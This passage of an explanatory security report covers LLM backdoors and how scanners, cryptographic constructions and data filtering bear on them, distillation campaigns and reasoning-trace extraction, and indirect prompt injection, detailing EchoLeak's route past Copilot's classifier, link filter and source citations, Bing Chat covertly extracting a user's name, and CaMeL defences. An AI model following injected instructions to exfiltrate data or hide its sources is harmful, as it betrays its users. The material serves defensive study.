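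The scanner also benefits because a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even quite different words could set off the backdoors it examined. In such cases, an approximate reconstruction of the trigger is enough to expose the model. But this advantage may not last. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning made Pythia respond to some near-misses of the trigger, and that further training on clean text soon restored normal behaviour on those, while the backdoor itself faded only slowly. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a backdoor to be this precise.

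Microsoft (2026) lists other limits. The scanner cannot examine a model that its owner offers only as an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers a developer has planted to identify copies of a model. Its threat model assumes the attacker planted the backdoor during fine-tuning. No one has tested whether 250 documents among 260 billion tokens would leak in the same way.

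A trigger may also be a topic, with no fixed string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let this model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to Harry Potter, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. They used a single sampling setting and short outputs, a weaker search than Microsoft's 510 settings, so this tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner. The result still suggests that the scanner's first step can find almost nothing when the trigger has no fixed wording.

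### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed that a dishonest trainer can plant a provably hidden backdoor, which the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and TrojAI were not designed to be. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval, without the bank being able to find out.

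The construction uses a *digital signature*, a cryptographic tool with two keys. The holder of the secret key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The firm treats part of each application as a message m and some digits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature z. It then builds the public check into the honest classifier h:

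- if z is a valid signature of m, return the answer the firm wants;
- otherwise, return h(m, z).

An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the two classifiers agree on every test the bank can run. Finding an input on which they differ would mean forging a signature. Only the firm can use the backdoor. Someone who sees many doctored applications still cannot doctor a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

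A bank that could read the model's internals might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide. Their second construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The firm trains the network honestly but draws those numbers from a doctored source that looks random. The secret is easier to steal in this construction, because the firm activates the backdoor by adding the same change to any input, and anyone who sees one input before and after can work out the change. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the signature idea to larger models that the firm has obfuscated, or scrambled to hide their workings while still letting them run, though a buyer could refuse a model in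 that form.

NIST's taxonomy overstates the result by describing these backdoors as information-theoretically undetectable, which would mean that no observer could find them even with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that no efficient algorithm can find them, and only if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The first construction assumes that secure signatures exist, and the second assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. An observer with unlimited time could try every possible signature until one worked. A bank can't do this, so the distinction makes little difference to it today, but the guarantee would fail if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems.

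The theorem also applies only to attackers who control the training. Someone who only publishes poisoned web pages cannot insert a signature check into a model. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods already detect the traces it leaves.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this can succeed even against undetectable backdoors, and without access to the weights. They used random self-reducibility, an idea from complexity theory in which the answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to several random ones.

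The standard illustration is a linear function f, with arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. For any number r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a suspect model computes a linear function f correctly except on a secret 1% of inputs. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is completely random, so it has a 1% chance of being a bad input, and the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. This holds for every x, including one that the attacker chose as a trigger. Taking the majority of three attempts, each with a new random r, lowers the error to about 0.1%.

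The method relies on the true function that the model is supposed to learn, which the attacker cannot change. This function must have enough structure to link the answer for one input to the answers for others. Linear functions have this structure, but nobody has found a similar equation for whether a photograph shows a cat or whether an email deserves a reply. The result therefore shows that an undetectable backdoor can be removable, but it doesn't provide a method that buyers of language models can use.

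The 2022 paper offers a defence for a wider range of tasks. The defence works much like randomised smoothing of images, with the same loss of accuracy. It blocks any backdoor whose trigger changes the input much less than the added noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a trigger that makes a larger change.

### Checking the supplier and the data

Because no scanner is reliable enough alone, Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including careful sourcing of data and checks on a model's *provenance*, the record of who made it and from what. With a signed record, a firm could notice that somebody had replaced a model file in transit, or that a download came from an impostor with a similar name. The firm could not have used it to detect the 250 documents, because the developer in that scenario is honest and the record would be accurate. A record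 of where each document came from would help only after someone discovered a backdoor, when the developer could trace and remove the source.

The record would have to prove how the model was trained to protect a buyer from a dishonest trainer. A firm can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran a given program on given data, but these methods multiply the computation required. With the second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the firm could pass such a check with a backdoored model because it would tamper only with the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the buyer would also have to supply the random numbers.

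Filtering the training data would probably have stopped the main attack that Souly and colleagues tested. Its poisoned documents contain several hundred random tokens in a row, which are so unpredictable that a perplexity filter should flag them. The documents for the language-switching backdoor would be harder to catch, since many ordinary web pages switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack in which a model learned to give a particular response to a prompt although neither appeared in its training data. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would miss that attack.

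False alarms matter much less here than they do for a mail assistant. The largest model's training data equal about 155 million documents of the poisoned ones' length. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 harmless documents, but that is only a thousandth of the data, and nobody would have to read them. The filter also does not need to be very thorough. Removing 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, which were too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expected this could publish 625 documents so that 250 remained after filtering, though a larger batch of similar pages is easier to notice.

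Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to act first. Someone who sends malicious emails can rewrite them after every failure, but a poisoner must commit to a set of documents before the developer chooses a filter, and may wait months to learn whether the attack worked. The developer can search the same data again whenever researchers describe a new poisoning method. Only developers who keep their training data and can afford to retrain the model if they find poisoned documents have this advantage.

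## Copying a model through its public interface

In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a finished model and uses the answers to build a copy. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because a company that sells access to a model has to provide answers to its customers. Developers usually sell this access through an API, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers.

A small model can be copied exactly. Take a spam filter that multiplies each of n features of a message by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total into a probability p that the message is spam:

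ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The attacker chooses the features x and reads p, so each answer gives one linear equation in n + 1 unknowns. For a filter with 1,000 weights, 1,001 well-chosen messages are enough to recover the model. If the service returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker needs more answers because each carries less information. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated extraction on small models in 2016.

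In 2024 researchers recovered the final layer of a production language model. The model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, but it computes all the scores from a much shorter list of numbers. The scores therefore follow a linear pattern, which the researchers used to work out the final layer. They could not recover the other layers. Researchers therefore knew about the attack well before 2026, although NIST's index omits it for generative systems.

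### Training a student on the answers

Nobody can solve for billions of weights in this way, so someone copying a large language model settles for a model that behaves similarly. The method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher":

1. Write prompts that exercise the wanted ability, such as repairing faulty code.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers.
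3. Discard the poor answers.
4. Fine-tune the student to make each remaining answer more probable.

The last step minimises

−(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the i-th of the n tokens in the teacher's answer. This is the logarithm of the student's perplexity on that answer. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the student then learns by trial and error from the grades. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

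The most useful output is the *reasoning trace*, the working that many models write before they answer. A student model trained on traces can imitate the method, which it would otherwise have to infer from the answers. Providers therefore hide the traces and show at most a summary. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a separate model that reconstructs plausible traces from the visible answers and summaries. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report using this approach with 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small student scored 76.0% on a mathematics test after training on the reconstructed traces, against 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

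### The campaigns reported in 2026

Three US developers reported large-scale distillation in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model show its full reasoning, apparently to copy that ability in languages other than English. Google said such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world but named none. The same day, OpenAI sent a memo about the Chinese company DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to the extract in The News, OpenAI had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source. The memo also refers to "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past OpenAI's defences, according to Taipei Times (2026).

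In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported larger campaigns that September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the table, an exchange is one prompt and its answer.

| Accused company | Reported | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
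| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks for agents |
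| Moonshot AI | September | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning traces |

The September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges over five campaigns. Also in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The six are the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI.

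These totals include only detected traffic, and they can change a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported on June 24 that Anthropic had counted nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba since April, from 25,000 fake accounts. If the September total is right, at least 122 million more exchanges took place between May and July. That would take about 41 days at Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million a day, but only 37 days of the period remained after June 24. Either the June count stopped well before the letter became public, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

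### No single request gives the copying away

In Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt, the sender asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to back its findings with complete reasoning. Any bank might send such a request. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A detector therefore has to examine groups of accounts over days or weeks.

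In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed accounts that shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and synchronized their requests. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to also look for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately, subscriptions used unusually heavily for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large firm's. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours nearly half of MiniMax's traffic had moved to it. Honest customers also try new models quickly, so a sudden switch is better evidence that suspicious accounts belong together than that any one of them is fraudulent.

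Such patterns can show that accounts are acting together, but not who controls them. To attribute the campaigns, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against that company's published product plans. Much of this evidence depends on mistakes that a more careful attacker could avoid.

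Many of the accused companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correctly identified account may serve more than one client.

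At its peak, Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 accounts, averaging roughly 850 exchanges per account per day. A busy coding agent can make hundreds of requests a day, so many of these accounts might have looked like those of heavy users. Moonshot's traffic was even harder to recognise by volume. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 accounts, and kept at least some of the answers for training. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. The requests also came from real users, so they would not have shared a template or concentrated on one ability. Anthropic detected the scheme anyway, presumably from signs in the accounts rather than in the requests.

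A provider is even less likely to notice a company that buys saved conversations, because the buyer never has to contact the provider. Operators of proxy services often keep their customers' conversations and sell them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles this route out as still hard to stop.

The signals also fit many legitimate customers. A company may open 500 accounts on one morning with one payment card. A software product may send the same prompt a million times with small changes, and researchers who test models may send thousands of questions about a single ability. These customers have no reason to hide that they are coordinated, so false identities are better evidence than repeated prompts. Anthropic published no false positive rate with its February report. Because fraudulent accounts are a minority,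 even a low rate could flag more honest customers than distillers.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Banning an account does little lasting harm to a network that can replace it, though the attacker needs another identity, email address and means of payment each time. A ban can also hurt legitimate companies, since some proxy services use API keys stolen from them. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes that attackers exploited most. Much of the burden falls on students and small firms, who may have few documents to prove who they are.

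Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This avoids alerting the attacker, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also receive altered answers and, unlike a banned customer, might never know to complain. The agencies add that the accused companies already check answers for signs of tampering.

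Filters that block requests for reasoning traces have to withstand deliberate testing. Anthropic describes a lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The filters rejected the vast majority, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. Anthropic could observe the testing because the lab had to do it on Anthropic's own system. When attackers spread their requests over several providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern, so Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing helps only if the indicators are accurate, because a mistaken one could cause a customer to lose access to several services.

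### Hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks

Providers that hide a model's reasoning from customers still need to return it to the model, which may need it to continue its work. To avoid storing all of this reasoning themselves, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sent it to the customer as an encrypted block. The customer's program could not read the block but sent it back with the next request, and the provider decrypted it for the model.

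Panfilov and colleagues found in July 2026 that the blocks were not tied to a conversation or a customer, and seldom to the model that had produced them. This let customers edit a conversation or switch to another model without losing the earlier reasoning. It also let an attacker pass a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same provider and get the weaker model to write out the contents, without having to overcome the strong model's defences. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720.

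The researchers had no original traces to check against, so they compared the recovered traces' lengths with the token counts the provider had reported. On 120 programming problems, most of the lengths were close to the reported counts. This is good evidence that the researchers had recovered most of the text, but it can't confirm every word.

The weakness also exposed people who had published records of their work with AI agents. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions, and 328 of the sessions leaked at least one sensitive item. Among these 328, the sessions from real users, not benchmark tests, contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Some users had probably removed secrets from the visible text without knowing that the encrypted blocks repeated them. An attacker could also hide instructions in a block. A victim who resumed someone else's session would then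 pass those instructions to the model without reading them.

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green told the providers that customers could reuse blocks outside their original context, but by Green's account they did not acknowledge any security implications. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had extracted Claude's reasoning by replaying blocks in new sessions. It is unclear whether the two companies learned of the weakness from Green. After Panfilov and colleagues disclosed their attack, the providers changed their systems, and by August the attack no longer worked.

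Panfilov and colleagues propose tying each block to its user and conversation, which would make it harder to switch models or shorten a long conversation. Storing the traces on the provider's servers would remove the blocks altogether, but would require more storage and a more complicated API. Preventing one model from using another's blocks was evidently possible, since no other Claude model tested could use blocks from Claude Fable 5. But no encryption scheme can fully protect the reasoning, because the model has to read it and an attacker may get the model to repeat it.

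Hiding a model's reasoning also disadvantages honest users, who must rely on the summaries. On one mathematics problem, Claude's summary described a methodical solution, but the decoded trace began with the model recalling the answer.

### Disputed evidence and a disputed word

Most of the figures on distillation come from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it names, and it used its February report to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the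 ladder". Chinese state-owned outlets published both articles. The ministry did not address specific evidence, such as the details that matched Moonshot's staff, but Anthropic had not published that evidence for others to examine.

Some dates in the US agencies' advisory are also puzzling. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 may explain part of the mismatch. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, but counts of exchanges cannot show how much of a model's ability came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's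 AI sector.

A little evidence comes from outside the companies. When Panfilov and colleagues started the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a short fragment of Claude's reasoning, the style of Kimi's answers shifted towards Claude's, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. They call this analysis exploratory. Training on Claude's answers would explain the shift, but so might Claude-written text that Moonshot had collected from the public web.

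The ministry also objects to the word "attack". It describes distillation as a neutral and common technique, and says that American companies have distilled Chinese models. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate, but objects to doing it covertly and without permission. The comparison with American companies is therefore inexact where the Chinese developers released their models for others to use. Using stolen cards or API keys is fraud whatever the buyer does with the answers. It is harder to classify a company that pays under its own name and trains on the answers against the seller's terms. The company has breached its contract, but whether this is also an attack depends on whether sellers should be able to control how customers use what they have bought.

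Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that extraction mainly puts developers at risk and does not typically endanger ordinary users. The forwarding schemes are an exception because they sent private data from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers to Anthropic, apparently without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic also sees a danger to the public, since a copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. In its research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. This concern would apply to any capable model released without safeguards, however it was trained.

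## EchoLeak, a data theft through an office assistant

Unlike model extraction, which mostly harms the company that sells a model, indirect prompt injection harms the people who use one. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could email an employee once, and Copilot would later send the outsider private company data without the employee clicking on anything. The flaw's number in the public register of security flaws is CVE-2025-32711, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

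### How an email becomes an instruction

When an employee asks Copilot about a project, a search program looks through the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant passages. It adds them to the model's input, next to Microsoft's instructions and the employee's question. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token according to

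p(next token | Microsoft's instructions, question, retrieved passages, answer so far)

The model receives everything after the bar as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put labels around an email, but the labels are only more tokens in that sequence. Training teaches the model to follow instructions, and nothing in the calculation limits this to instructions from Microsoft or the employee. So if a retrieved email contains a request, the model may act on it, using any private material in its input.

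The attacker first has to get the email retrieved. Search programs of this kind commonly turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and d, which point in similar directions when the topics are similar. They then rank the passages by

similarity = q · d / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This score ignores who wrote a passage, so a stranger's email can outrank an internal report. According to Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the researchers did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked. They wrote one long email that touched on many routine office matters, so that some part of it would match many different questions.

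The attacker also needed a way to get the data out, since Copilot could not send email on its own. A web address can carry data, because the owner of a site sees the full address that a visitor's browser requests. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and write it into an address on the attacker's site. In the first version, the employee had to click on the link. The researchers then had the model present the address as the location of a picture, which a browser loads automatically.

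Microsoft had a safeguard at each stage:

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the model's input | A classifier that looks for prompt injections | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| The answer contains an outside address | A filter that removes links and pictures from outside sites | The filter missed a less common way of writing them |
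| The browser loads the picture | A list of sites from which the page may load pictures | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
| The employee checks where the answer came from | Copilot's references to its sources | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The classifier's task was the hardest, because a request to gather some project files is an ordinary sentence in an office email, and only its effect on Copilot made it an attack. Ravia adds that good training data for such classifiers are scarce, because injections can be written on almost any topic and in almost any tone or language. Ravia thinks the clearest warning sign was that an email from outside the company referred to information it did not contain. Aim built a commercial product to detect this sign, but it also appears in legitimate emails, such as a client's request for the latest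 figures.

### Five months to repair, and no known victim

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before they found the flaw, according to an interview with Aim's technical chief, Adir Gruss, in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and completed the repair on its own servers that month. Aim published its findings on June 11. Gruss thought five months was very long for such a repair. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

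Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of no victims. Outsiders cannot check this, and the attack hid its source from the employee. But Microsoft was well placed to look for traces, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

Prompt injection occurs outside research. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts in which 31 companies told AI assistants to remember them as trusted sources or to recommend them first. Biasing an assistant's advice is a much milder aim than stealing files, but a user who asks about health or money may never learn why the assistant favours one product.

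### What researchers had foreseen in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described this class of attack in *Not what you've signed up for*, two years before EchoLeak. They argued that an attacker could control a model remotely by placing instructions in material it was likely to retrieve. The dangers they listed included attacks on personal assistants that can read emails, access personal data and send messages. In a May 2023 revision, they named Microsoft 365 Copilot as an early example of a product that processed incoming messages automatically.

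In one of their tests, a hidden instruction told Microsoft's Bing Chat to find out the user's name without raising suspicion. The model asked friendly questions about work, learned that the user was a journalist and eventually offered a link with the name written into it. The instruction specified none of these tactics. The researchers also built a mock assistant with a mailbox and an address book. One injected email made it forward the same instructions to the user's contacts, and another injection survived a restart because the assistant had saved it in its memory.

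The 2023 paper thus covered how EchoLeak got in, what its goal was and, roughly, how it got data out. Microsoft evidently knew the danger too, since it had built a classifier for injections. But the paper could not show which ways of writing a link Microsoft's filter would miss, or which of about 30 entries on a list of permitted sites would forward a request elsewhere. Those facts concerned one product and could change with any update. The weak points were also harmless on their own. A service that fetches outside addresses has legitimate uses, and it became dangerous only when combined with a model that would write secrets into an address. Aim's researchers knew what to look for because they knew the class of attack, but they still had to find a gap in every safeguard.

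Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", saw less novelty in EchoLeak and described it as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products. All of them combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way of sending data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same kind of theft wherever it occurs. A developer can act on this forecast by removing one of the three conditions, without knowing which email will carry an attack or when. The ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, because an office assistant that cannot read mail or files is of little use.

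In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reach a similar result when they rate eight possible defences, none of which they tested. They expect strict limits on what the browser may load to stop the clickless theft, but do not expect labels around outside text to be enough. Their table marks a default of using only internal sources as a failure against the theft, which conflicts with their statement in the text that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The statement in the text is more convincing, since the attack cannot begin if the model never reads the email.

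Blocking one route for stealing data leaves the others open. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records another flaw that let attackers extract Copilot users' data through a specially written web address. Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

### Why the risk may be permanent

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, because language models cannot separate commands from other text the way databases can. Detectors, special training and labels around outside text are all attempts to add that separation, and each can fail.

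David C proposes a different comparison, the *confused deputy*, which is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In EchoLeak, the outsider could not open the company's files, but Copilot could. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the check would depend on the same model that the attacker is trying to confuse.

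Developers should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage with ordinary code that the model cannot override. They should also log failed actions, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. David C suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s but which peaked around 2010, after many websites had begun to use databases. Safer defaults made it rare after a decade of breaches.

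The argument is strongest against promises of certainty, but it does not show that the success rate of attacks must stay high. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, and most learn not to follow every instruction they read. Gruss thinks that future models might separate the two better. Some models of 2026 already resist nearly all attacks in static tests, though adaptive attackers may succeed more often. The argument concerns only the model, so it leaves open whether a program around the model could enforce that separation.

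### CaMeL, a plan that the email cannot change

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built such a program, CaMeL, in 2025. It develops a 2023 idea by Willison, who explains both in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The system uses two models. The *privileged* model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program, but it never sees the contents of emails or files. The *quarantined* model reads those contents and extracts information from them, but it has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the plan.

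Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the notes. The privileged model writes the plan below before the system opens the notes.

| Step in the plan | Performed by | What the hidden instruction can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the meeting notes | Search tool | Nothing |
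| 2. Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The name |
| 3. Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The address |
| 4. Fetch the document with that name | File tool | Which document arrives, through step 2 |
| 5. Send the document to that address | Mail tool, if the rules allow it | Who would receive it, through step 3 |

The hidden instruction cannot add a sixth step that forwards the whole mailbox, because the model that writes the steps never reads it. Security researchers call this protection *control-flow integrity*. Willison's original design offered only this protection, which is not enough here because the instruction can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address in step 3. The plan would then send the document to the attacker.

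CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so the interpreter can trace the address in step 5 to the notes. A policy might let the assistant send mail automatically to addresses the user already trusts but require the user's approval for any other, including the attacker's. The check is a fixed rule in ordinary code, so wording in the notes cannot make the interpreter skip it.

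EchoLeak shows why CaMeL's policies matter. The email only needed Copilot to write a certain address into its answer. The browser then loaded a picture from that address, with no extra action by Copilot. A quarantined model that read the email together with private files could have written the same address into a summary. CaMeL would reliably stop this only if it had a policy that treats loading an outside picture as sending data to the picture's owner.

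### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

AgentDojo, a common test of such defences, has 35 attacker goals and 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports results with and without CaMeL on three of AgentDojo's four areas. The attacks in the table come from a fixed list.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
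|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also prevented the assistants from finishing many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from an adapted version, in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. That paper promotes a competing system, which completed 59.

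Some tasks fail under CaMeL because its privileged model has to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, see how it is laid out and then decide what to do next. CaMeL's privileged model must write a program to handle the file without seeing it, so developers have to describe in advance the format of everything a tool might return. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

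Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the policies on where data may go, so their figures don't show how much those policies reduce performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on. The number was the same for both models tested, which suggests that the policies set the limit. However well a model plans, it can't complete a task that requires a forbidden transfer of data unless someone relaxes the rule or approves an exception.

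Users who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading, and somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he still finds such rules hard to think through. He nevertheless considers CaMeL the first credible defence, because it does not rely on another model to catch attacks.

### What the separation leaves uncovered

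CaMeL keeps instructions and data apart, so it has trouble with any task whose steps are in the untrusted material. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the email.

An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the program takes. This matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. One common branch closes a website's cookie notice. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity did not help because the agent had followed its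 plan exactly. Policies are difficult to write for such agents because the same click might close a window or delete a file. Even without policies, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

The guarantee can also disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages, and protected each with CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider as well. The coordinator and the database agent correctly handled the database text as untrusted. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and obeyed the hidden instruction, although each agent had followed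 its own rules. The researchers proved that this gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, as long as users can ask for one tool's output to go to another.

Their remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to pass the tags between agents. In a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own protection and zero with the separate channels. On the industrial test, the channels reduced task completion by another 3.2 percentage points. Because so few attacks succeeded once each agent had its own protection, the results are better evidence that the gap exists than of how often attackers could use it. An attacker who knew how the agents divided their work could target the gap directly.

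### The Word document that copies its instructions

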